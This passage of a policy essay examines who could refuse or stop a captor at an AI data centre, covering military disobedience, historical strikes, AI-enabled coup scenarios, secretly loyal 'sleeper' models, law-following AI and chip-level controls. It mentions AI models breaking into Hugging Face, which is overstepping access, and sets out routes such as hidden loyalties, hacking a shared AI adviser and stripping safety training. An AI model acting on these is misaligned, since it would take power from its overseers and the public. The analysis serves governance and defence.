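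When it is unclear whether an order is lawful, a soldier is much safer obeying than refusing. He faces punishment if he refuses and the judge finds the order lawful, but if he obeys an unlawful order he has a defence, unless he knew it was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known.

Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, adds that American military law never defines an unlawful order and has no criminal penalty for failing to disobey one. In his experience advising on orders as a military lawyer, soldiers are less likely to question an order if it comes from somebody of high rank, if the task is routine, and if they trust the person giving it. This trust includes the belief that a lawyer has checked the order. All three conditions could easily hold for soldiers sent to guard a data centre.

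Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders to include any order beyond the authority of the person giving it, and to make it an offence to obey one. The Los Angeles deployment suggests that a legal duty to disobey such orders would give soldiers little help in deciding what to do. Two appeals judges who had let the deployment go ahead in June 2025 found it unlawful sixteen months later, with briefs from both sides to consider. A Guard soldier would have had to reach the same conclusion before deploying. Most of the 4,000 soldiers would probably have escaped punishment under Maurer's proposal, because he would keep the defence for people who could not have known that an order was unlawful.

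Refusing a presidential order carries less legal risk for senior officers than for their subordinates. Maurer (2024), in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency*, argues that it would be nearly impossible to convict a senior officer of disobedience for refusing the president's direct order, because the main offences concern orders from military superiors and the president is a civilian. The officer mainly risks his career, since the president can still remove him and appoint someone who will comply. If the replacement passes the order on, every subordinate who refuses it risks a court martial and possibly prison.

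*The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas 2026) recommends that an officer who receives a lawful order that could still do damage send a written objection to the commander, with a copy to an inspector general. The commander still decides what happens. In a dispute over compute that lasted months, this record might help Congress see a pattern that no single officer could see. But an objection would not delay soldiers who had been ordered to a data center that same night.

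Stalling would delay them, and in South Korea a few hours of it were enough. It may also be safer than open refusal, because the manual does not count failure through carelessness or forgetfulness as wilful disobedience. Such failure may be a different offence, but it may be hard to prove in court that a soldier was slow on purpose.

### What troops say they would do

Soldiers say they are more willing to refuse orders than the legal risks would suggest. In June 2025 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops, and only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", according to The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). But when the researchers described specific crimes, such as shooting civilians or torturing prisoners, between a third and half said they would disobey.

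The troops' answers also depended on what they had just been asked. Of those asked straight away whether they would drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. If a few questions can make that much difference, a phone call from a worried relative or a speech by an officer might make as much. Charli Carpenter, who directs the research group, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would really disobey, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. The survey also asked about atrocities, and far fewer soldiers would presumably refuse to stand outside a data centre.

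Senior officers claim more freedom to disobey. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation* reports on a survey of lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents at American war colleges. Just over 87 per cent thought that top officers could, under certain circumstances, disobey a civilian's order that was lawful but immoral or unwise. Top officers have no legal right to do this. The figure probably overstates how many would do it, because it's easy to agree with a statement qualified by "under certain circumstances".

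In an experiment reported in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield 2026), American servicemembers disagreed about how to respond to a president who undermined democracy. A pro-democracy message from members of both parties in Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. This seems to conflict with Singh's finding that generals are the best at bringing other officers over to their side, but Oberfield asked people about an imagined case, whereas Singh's officers were in a real one and trying to guess who would win.

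Soldiers who object often try to leave. The Center on Conscience and War normally helps about 50 people a year apply for discharge as conscientious objectors. It helped about 140 in the months after the war with Iran began in February 2026, according to The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump*. But about 1.3 million Americans are on active duty, and a battalion that loses one soldier can keep operating.

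### Berlin in 1920 and the control towers in 1981

Civilians have sometimes stopped armed men who already held a capital. On 13 March 1920 a brigade of about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders would not fight the brigade, and the elected government fled to Dresden and then Stuttgart. The plotters were doing well by Luttwak's standard, since the other troops were not intervening.

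But the trade unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike, and as many as 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Many senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's instructions, and the central bank refused to pay him without a proper signature. He held the government's buildings but could do almost nothing with them. He gave up on 17 March and later fled to Sweden.

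It's hard to say whether the strike or the civil servants did more to defeat Kapp. The strike could not have gone on for long, because it put pressure on everybody in Berlin, including its supporters. The civil servants' refusal harmed the public much less and was aimed directly at Kapp. In a dispute over a data centre, administrators who withheld their credentials would be in a similar position to the bank's officials. Kapp's own side was also breaking up by the fourth day, and a better organised group might have lasted longer.

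The Berlin strikers knew that others would join them, because the call to strike was public and came from organisations they already belonged to. They also could not be replaced, because there was no spare workforce large enough for a whole city.

American air traffic controllers had the first advantage in 1981 but not the second. About 13,000 of them went on strike on 3 August, although federal law forbade it. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000, around two-thirds of the workforce.

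The government had prepared for this. Supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military controllers ran the towers, and the aviation authority cut flights to what they could handle. Most flights were operating again within days. The strikers had lost long before the system fully recovered, which took years.

The comparison with a data centre depends on how much of the site's normal work a captor needs. Running half the normal flights was enough to defeat the 1981 controllers' strike, and a captor who wanted only inference could also manage with part of the site. To train on the whole site, he would need nearly all the staff back. He would also have more trouble replacing them if nobody else in the building had done the job before. Many of the supervisors in 1981 were former controllers, but a data centre's managers may never have configured a cluster.

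### A threat to leave OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees got what they wanted without refusing any work. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days Microsoft had offered him a job, and most of the staff had signed a letter saying they might follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the board left.

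Refusal doesn't always favour the side with legal authority. The board was legally entitled to dismiss him, and it would have kept the models, the contracts and the company's name, but it would have had almost nobody to build the next model.

The employees were in an unusually good position to threaten to leave. Microsoft had said it would hire all of them, so they had little to lose by leaving. Staying under the board could have cost them money, because the dispute threatened a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Each person could also see how many colleagues had already signed. The first signatories took some risk, but the 600th may have felt that not signing was riskier. Some people probably signed for that reason, and we can't tell how many of the 700 would have left.

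Employees took a milder step in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026. They made a request without threatening to stop work if nobody acted on it. An employer can turn down such a letter without losing any engineers. The letter may still matter later if employees learn from it how many of their colleagues share their worries.

### When a whole company unit refuses

Staff can also defy their head office by obeying their local manager, which takes much less courage. In June 2020, the board of Arm China, the Chinese joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu. He refused to go, and he was still the company's registered legal representative and kept its seal, a stamp that makes a document binding on a Chinese company. Wu ran Arm China for nearly two more years, until the authorities in Shenzhen registered new representatives in April 2022.

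The seal worked rather like an administrator's credential. The board had the legal right to appoint somebody else, but banks, officials and customers recognised the person who held the seal. Arm's shareholders won the vote in 2020, but the seal protected Wu until a local government registry accepted his replacements.

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips, many of them for cars, and belongs to a Chinese company, Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, and a court in Amsterdam then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. In October Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary told its employees that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands unless local managers had approved them.

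Most of Nexperia's chips went through final assembly at a factory in Dongguan, and China's government had restricted exports from it. The head office responded by cutting off the factory's supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are made. Each side could stop the other's work, but neither could easily both make the wafers and assemble the chips, and carmakers ran short of parts. In November the Dutch government suspended its order.

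An employee in Dongguan had little reason to side with the Dutch. Her local manager arranged her pay, and the police and courts around her were Chinese. The instruction to disobey went to everybody at once, so she didn't have to wonder whether she would be the only one disobeying. Staff at an American company's data centre abroad might face the same situation if the host government quarrelled with the US government and the local managers took the host's side. The head office could still lock them out of the control plane, which is a faster and more complete response than withholding wafers.

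These units did not have to persuade each employee to rebel, so they would be just as useful to a local manager who was in the wrong.

### Five groups that watch each other

Suppose a captor needs all five groups in the first table to use an American site, and each group complies with probability 0.8. If the groups decide independently, the probability that all five comply is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the probability that at least one refuses is about 67 per cent.

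If someone trying to stop the site asks the same five groups to withhold their work, and each agrees with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent. This slightly overstates the chance of stopping the site, because the machines will keep running if the police alone refuse to work. If only the technicians and the administrators can stop the machines, the chance that at least one of those two groups agrees is 96 per cent.

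If the site were on an Army base, a captor who commanded the Army would not need the private guards or the sheriff. That would reduce the groups he needs from five to three and raise his chance of using the site to 0.8³, or 51 per cent.

But the groups will not decide independently. Technicians will notice whether the guards let the newcomers in, and a police chief will ask what the Guard is doing. As in Singh's game, each would rather not be on the losing side. Suppose the news makes the person giving the orders look strong three times in four, and each group then complies with probability 0.95. The rest of the time he looks weak, and each group complies with probability 0.35. Each group's average probability of complying is still 0.8. In the extreme case, the first group decides and the other four copy it.

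| How the groups decide | All five comply with a captor who wants use | At least one agrees to stop the site |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 99.97% |
| After hearing the same news | 58% | 97% |
| By copying the first group | 80% | 80% |

Watching one another therefore helps the captor who wants use, and it makes denial a little less certain. 

Whether a refusal spreads can also depend on one person, which the averages don't show. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in 1978, and it applies equally to refusals. Suppose that ten engineers keep the cooling running. The first will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse if one colleague has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten refuse, and the captor has no cooling. But if the second engineer waits for two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses, and the captor has to replace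 just one person.

A survey would show almost no difference between these two teams. This is another reason to be careful with the polls of soldiers, which measure how willing each person is to refuse but not whether anyone would join the first person who does.

It also matters whether people can see each other refuse. The signatures at OpenAI were easy to count. At a data centre, the night shift may not know what the day shift did, and the administrators may be in another state. The troops at South Korea's election commission took the phones of the five employees on the night shift, so the employees could not have found out what anyone else was doing.

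The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research The Conversation describes, found similar evidence in real cases of troops disobeying illegal orders. Once one person has disobeyed, others find the courage to do so more easily, and people who refuse are most effective when they do it openly. Some of the troops in the Amherst survey said they would get out of an unlawful order by becoming "violently ill". That is safer for the soldier, but his colleagues may believe he is ill, and then his refusal can't encourage them to disobey.

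## Could AI replace the people whose refusal matters?

Berlin's tram drivers in 1920 and OpenAI's engineers in 2023 got their way partly because the people in charge needed their work. They would have had much less power if machines could have done it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could give a ruler such machines, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy.

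Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running, which gives all these people a share of the power. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they called these abilities far beyond those of existing AI. A ruler with such AI could replace anyone who might refuse an order, including the allies who had helped him win, once the coup was over.

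### Loyalty and access

The first of three things that would make such a coup more likely is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to want military robots to follow his commands. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says programming robots this way might be completely legal under current US law, although he thinks it would go against the intention of the Constitution.

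AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at an AI developer is the person most likely to arrange this. The executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model would then build the same loyalty into its successor, and the armed forces could eventually buy one of these models. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until a set moment, but in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

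Finally, a few people may have AI that nobody else can use. Developers run new models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive or a president might demand a version without safeguards. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. Someone with exclusive access could use it to plan a political campaign, hack an opponent or hide a loyalty in an AI system so well that outsiders couldn't find it.

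Openly loyal AI, which does exactly what its owner tells it, is the simplest of these dangers because it requires neither secrecy nor a technical failure.

### A coup with a tenth of the army

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could give the order to robots that the armed forces designed to obey him. A developer could activate a loyalty hidden in the robots' AI. Somebody with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over robots already in service, or somebody with automated factories could secretly build a private force. Only the last method works before the armed forces have widely deployed autonomous weapons, but it depends on AI that can do years of weapons research in months.

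None of the four requires a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, as Luttwak also argued. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent of the machines would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis.

Machines with a standing instruction to stay out of domestic disputes might suit plotters better than human soldiers do, even though the instruction sounds like a sensible precaution. In the invented example of ten units, one piece of bad news may bring a waiting commander out against the coup, but a machine with this instruction would keep waiting whatever the news. The two divisions that saved President Diem in Saigon in 1960 would have stayed where they were if they had followed such an instruction.

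Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a narrower rule, under which autonomous weapons could act at home only against foreign invaders and other AI systems. The weapons could still resist a coup by AI systems, but a country that relied on this rule would have to keep enough human soldiers to deal with human rebels.

AI could help plotters even without robots. In one of the report's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support. The Turkish plotters of 2016 had no channel like this. If officers used such an adviser and knew their colleagues did too, it might be the nearest modern equivalent of a national radio station. It would probably run in a data centre, so whoever controlled that data centre could affect a coup within hours.

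### Which jobs at a data centre could AI do now?

In the future that Davidson and colleagues describe, a captor could replace everyone at a data centre. Today, AI is much closer to replacing people who work on computers than those who work with their hands or carry weapons. The table gives a rough judgement for a site like the imagined 300 MW one.

| Work | What AI can probably do now | What still needs people |
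|---|---|---|
| Administering the machines | Much of the routine configuration and fault-finding | Supplying credentials and catching serious mistakes |
| Adapting the model | Writing and running much of the code | Deciding what to try and whether it worked |
| Repairing power, cooling and servers | Spotting faults in sensor data and ordering parts | Nearly all the physical work |
| Guarding the gates | Watching cameras and checking passes | Stopping an intruder |
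| Holding the site against an armed force | Helping to fly drones and watch the surroundings | Occupying the buildings and dealing with crowds |

OpenAI's models used many of an administrator's skills to break into Hugging Face, which is some evidence for the first row. But the break-in is poor evidence that AI would make a good administrator for a captor, who wants one that does only what he asks.

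Repair is different because even if AI could identify a failed accelerator, someone would still have to go to the rack to fix it. A captor who wanted only to run inference could leave failed chips alone for months, but would need someone to fix a failed cooling pump much sooner.

Replacing only the people who work with software would give a captor limited help, because the electricians and cooling engineers could still stop him. The imagined site needs the holders of seven layers to cooperate. If AI did the work of the control-plane administrators and the developer's engineers, he would need only five. His chance of using the site would rise from 48 to 59 per cent if each holder cooperates with probability 0.9, and from about 1 to 3 per cent if each cooperates with probability 0.5.

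A host government that seized a foreign company's site would gain more from AI, because it would mainly lack the company's administrators, who are abroad. Capable AI might help the government's engineers install a new control plane and run an openly published model. Credentials would remain an obstacle, because the engineers would need authorization to configure the machines as well as the knowledge to do it.

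### An AI workforce needs buildings

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would depend on the data centres where it ran. If opponents could shut these down, they could stop a large part of his workforce at once.

The number of data centres he would need is extremely uncertain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Davidson and colleagues assume an Nvidia H100 chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the company gets 40 per cent of this in practice. On these assumptions, the imagined site's 150,000 accelerators would do 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

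| Operations per second for one AI worker | Workers the imagined site could run | Sites needed for 1.3 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 12 million | About a tenth of one |
| 10¹⁵ | 120,000 | 11 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | About 1,100 |

The last column uses the number of Americans on active duty. Newer chips and the AI's ability to work day and night would both reduce the number of sites.

Davidson and colleagues think the top row is closer to the truth. If so, the ruler could run his whole workforce at any of dozens of large sites, and opponents who held one of them would achieve little. In the middle row, he would need eleven sites, which would have about 1,650 permanent staff in total if each had 150. He would have replaced 1.3 million people who might refuse with 1,650, few enough to pay very well or watch closely. Each of them would also matter far more than one soldier does today.

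Denying a ruler the data centres would work better against AI officials than against AI soldiers. Combat drones and robots would presumably carry their own computers, because an enemy can jam their radio links. They could keep following their last orders after a data centre shut down, and a coup may be over in hours. An AI civil service would require the ruler to keep the data centres running for as long as he governed.

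### Cautious armies and visible robots

Another reason for doubt is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and people would notice a robot army. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that even in ordinary war, complexity and uncertainty tend to frustrate ambitious plans for automation, and that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide.

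Davidson and colleagues accept that militaries will be cautious, but expect competition to weaken that caution. Once millions of AI systems are designing weapons, each country will fear falling behind. Warnings about coups may then seem speculative compared with a foreign threat, and in a war, militaries could rush to deploy robots with few checks. This reply depends on very fast AI progress. If weapons research speeds up only a little, there may be years to test the machines and argue about whom they should obey.

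Visibility is weak protection against a president who claims the right to command the robots. Davidson told AXRP that such a president would do everything "in plain sight" and defend each step as legitimate. The president's opponents would have to defeat him politically before the robots were deployed, because afterwards he could use them to clear away protesters.

The variety of military AI systems is a better protection against a company that plots in secret. Davidson expects an automated military to contain hundreds of different AI systems that control hundreds of kinds of equipment. A general-purpose model with a hidden loyalty would have to help design many of these systems so that one group controlled them all, while contractors and security officers looked for flaws. He admits that such a plot might be impossible.

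### Rivals with AI of their own

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that if the plotters have exclusive access, everyone else's AI is worse. If the military AI openly obeys the president, his opponents may have equally good AI but cannot install it in military robots, because the government decides what software those robots run. Their AI can give excellent advice but has no legal authority to act on it.

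In a data centre, too, a better model is little use to someone without credentials. Having several developers still helps if the government buys from more than one. Davidson suggests that two companies' models could examine each other for hidden loyalties, or that one could control a robot while the other could shut it down.

Filan also thought that an executive who trained AI to deceive everyone else should worry that it was deceiving him. Davidson was not persuaded, because the executive could use private tests that nobody had taught the AI to pass, and might already have decided that the model was safe enough to sell. But Davidson agreed that a company worried about this would hesitate to spread its AI through the armed forces, which it would need to do quickly if it was planning a coup.

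When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require two uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40 per cent, which gives 16 per cent. He then wondered whether he should go higher, because a president and a company would be separate routes to a coup. The estimate reflects how seriously he takes the danger, but the steps are too vague for anyone to check it.

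### Building AI that refuses

A government could use AI that refuses some orders instead of keeping people in every important job. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls loyal agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

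O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into computer code, as legal scholars used to imagine, because AI can read ordinary legal texts, search for new statutes and court decisions, and consult a lawyer in a hard case. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that comply. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI agent could have legal duties under this scheme without the full rights of a legal person.

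The usual alternative is to make developers or users pay for the harm their AI does. O'Keefe and colleagues also support this, but it is weakest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before a government gives an agent any power, it should verify that the agent obeys the law even when told to break it. The government would have to check the version in use, since whoever holds a model's weights may be able to train it to stop refusing.

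An AI agent has an advantage over a soldier who doubts an order, because the threat of prison does not deter it and its designers can choose the level of certainty required for it to refuse.

But the choice is hard. Two of the judges in the Los Angeles case first allowed the National Guard deployment and later found it unlawful. Davidson and colleagues, who also want AI to follow the law, consider three ways to handle unclear cases and find a danger in each.

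- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, which gives the writer too much power.
- It could obey a committee, but then the committee could stage a coup.
- It could interpret the text by itself, but somebody might find a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

They recommend testing models on an enormous number of strange cases before relying on them. In the interview, Davidson suggested that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith. In June 2025 such an AI would have had the first Los Angeles appeal ruling as a guide and might well have obeyed.

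Copies of one model are also likely to make the same decision, so an automated force may all refuse or all obey. Suppose a model obeys an unlawful order with probability 0.8. A force that runs only that model refuses 20 per cent of the time. If an operation needs five such models, from different developers, to obey, and they decide independently, at least one refuses 67 per cent of the time. But requiring all five to obey also blocks more lawful orders. If each model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of lawful orders, the five together block about 10 per cent, which few generals would accept.

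### A veto for developers

A private company usually trains the refusals into the model. A developer that chose when a government's AI refused could block the policy of elected officials, and the officials might discover this only in an emergency. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised a similar worry.

Existing law on human agents, such as brokers who act for clients, offers a way to limit this power. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which mainly discusses commercial AI, objects when a developer's own idea of harmlessness interferes with the loyalty an agent owes its user. It concludes that developers should train AI agents to be loyal unless an action would break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with somebody's values. If a company trained a model to refuse lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, the company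 would be adding its own policy to the rules a legislature had made.

In practice the company would still have some influence, because it would train the model's interpretation of unclear laws. Publishing the rules would help, and several developers already publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. Davidson and colleagues want these to forbid helping with a coup. For military AI, they propose showing the full document to several independent parties and publishing a version without the sensitive parts. They also think contracts should let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses, which would deliberately give the company some of the veto power that critics fear. That power seems easier to defend in a public contract that both sides have signed than in training that only one side understands.

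A model that followed the law strictly would also carry out bad laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could end civil disobedience and give unprecedented legal power to the people who control them. Davidson conceded a similar point when Filan observed that the United States began with an illegal act. An AI administrator that obeyed the Myanmar junta's laws would probably have switched on the surveillance equipment that Telenor refused to activate.

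## Can control be built into chips and divided among several parties?

Someone who seizes a data center may be able to replace a model that refuses his orders with a different one on the same machines. A limit built into the chips would apply to any model he ran. If people in several places had to approve a change to that limit, he could not remove it just by holding the building. Such limits are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of a chip or server that reports or restricts what people do with it. Most of these mechanisms exist only as designs.

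### Why governments look to the hardware

The usual argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model almost for free, but two people can't both use a chip's full capacity at the same time. Sastry and colleagues identified four properties that make compute governable, and some of these have weakened since.

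| Property | The claim in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large, power-hungry building | The buildings are still easy to find, but smugglers have moved many chips out of sight |
| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it | True of the holder, but a state that bans sales to a company can't easily stop it renting chips abroad |
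| Quantifiable | Officials can count chips and measure their speed | Still true, but the count is a poorer guide to what the chips can produce |
| Made by few suppliers | One company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, with machines that only ASML makes | Probably the least changed |

Detectability seems to have weakened most. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, said smugglers' shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A shipment of 10,000 would be about 7 per cent of the accelerators at the imagined 300 MW site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that one investigation linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed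 denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted every one of its chips there.

Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of smuggling them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The data centre's operator can still cut them off, but the US government has to identify them and then persuade or compel the operator to do so.

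Computing power has also become a weaker guide to a model's ability. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives figures a fifth to a quarter as large for two models it cites as near-frontier in their time: 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Changing a finished model can cost very little. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

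Sastry and colleagues expected this trend and argued that the best models will still need the most computing power, so only a few organisations will be able to build them. This argument is good if the danger comes from whoever leads the field, but much weaker against a captor who would be content with a year-old model.

The supply chain is still narrow enough that a bill in Congress, the Match Act, can target the few foreign companies that make the most advanced chipmaking tools. But export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, as Sastry and colleagues warned.

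### Checking where a chip is

The simplest hardware-enabled mechanism checks a chip's location by timing its answers.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, with which it can prove its identity.
2. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a question.
3. The chip signs an answer with its key and returns it.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer. An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, so the test can prove that a chip is near the landmark but not that it is far away.

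The test can usually show only which country a chip is in, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It also depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in another device near the landmark and take the chip anywhere.

Location checks would help very little in a struggle over a data centre, because capturing the building does not move the chips. A stricter version would make a chip restrict itself whenever it could not reach a landmark server. Whoever ran the landmark servers could then disable a site by not responding to its chips, even if the chips had not moved.

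### Licences that run out

A chip's owner controls the cables and can block a remote stop signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote switch is a permission that expires. A regulator or another authority would sign a digital licence with an end date for a particular chip, which would check the signature and run until that date. Without a renewal, the chip would stop, slow down or fall back to a small set of permitted tasks, so a captor who cut the network connection would lose full use of the chip when the licence expired.

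The length of the licence matters a great deal if a captor seizes a site at a random moment in the licence period and the authority refuses to renew it.

| Length of licence | Average time left | Chance that at least two weeks are left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 53% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 84% |

Even a seven-day licence would often outlast a coup, so this mechanism is mainly useful in disputes that last weeks or months. Shorter licences also make the authority a point of failure. If its office were out of action for more than a week, every site on seven-day licences would stop, and the imagined site would lose about $20 million in revenue a day. The chip would also need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

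### Sealed chips that enforce rules

Petrie and colleagues, whose report the British research agency ARIA commissioned, propose a more ambitious device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.
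3. The guarantee processor applies a set of rules. For example, it might block a training run above a certain size, or stop anyone from copying a model's weights to a machine without the same protection.
4. If somebody opens the case, separate circuits erase the secret keys. They may also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.
5. Every few months the guarantee processor needs an update signed by whoever controls the rules, or it stops the chip from working.

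An armed faction that captured a site with these devices could not simply carry off the weights, and might be unable to run a developer's model without its safeguards. But the device can check only the computation. Petrie and colleagues admit that it can't distinguish somebody searching for a software flaw to repair it from somebody who wants to exploit it. Presumably it also couldn't distinguish a lawful manager from a captor with the manager's credentials, as long as both gave permitted instructions.

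Sastry and colleagues describe a simpler, partial measure, in which chips exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips and very slowly with everything else. A thief could not combine chips from several places into a large training cluster, but someone who captured an intact site would also capture its approved group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on approved groups and expiring licences in the meantime.

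### What is on sale, and what Congress may require

Nvidia already sells GPUs that can encrypt the data they process and prove their identity to another computer. Since December 2025 it has offered Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips and that can estimate the chips' location. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

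Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is less than half the number at Colossus 1 alone. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not announced penalties for refusing them. A customer could probably hide some machines by leaving the software off them, provided no inspector counted them.

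| Mechanism | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Encryption and proof of identity | In Nvidia's data-centre GPUs |
| Location estimates | In software that some customers install |
| Compulsory tracking of exported chips | In a bill that is close to passing |
| Government licences that expire | Proposed |
| Sealed chips with a guarantee processor | Proposed |

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. His version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. Commerce would also study further mechanisms with the Defense Department and could later make them compulsory. The study would include ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which is the closest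 the bill comes to an off switch.

Some House versions were milder. One text from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days, and another of the committee's drafts would let periodic on-site audits count as a security mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By November the bill was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

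Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland says the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so regularly counting the chips might be enough to comply.

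The Act would do little to settle who controls a data centre. It concerns chips sent abroad, while most AI compute is in the United States. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would not require anyone to be able to stop a system.

### The nuclear precedent

In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them mounted on its allies' aircraft and missiles. American officials worried that the people handling them could use one without permission. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American weapons in NATO countries. The crews did not have the codes, so a mutinous unit that took a bomb could not set it off. Sastry and colleagues cite these locks as a precedent for requiring several people to authorise a dangerous AI training run.

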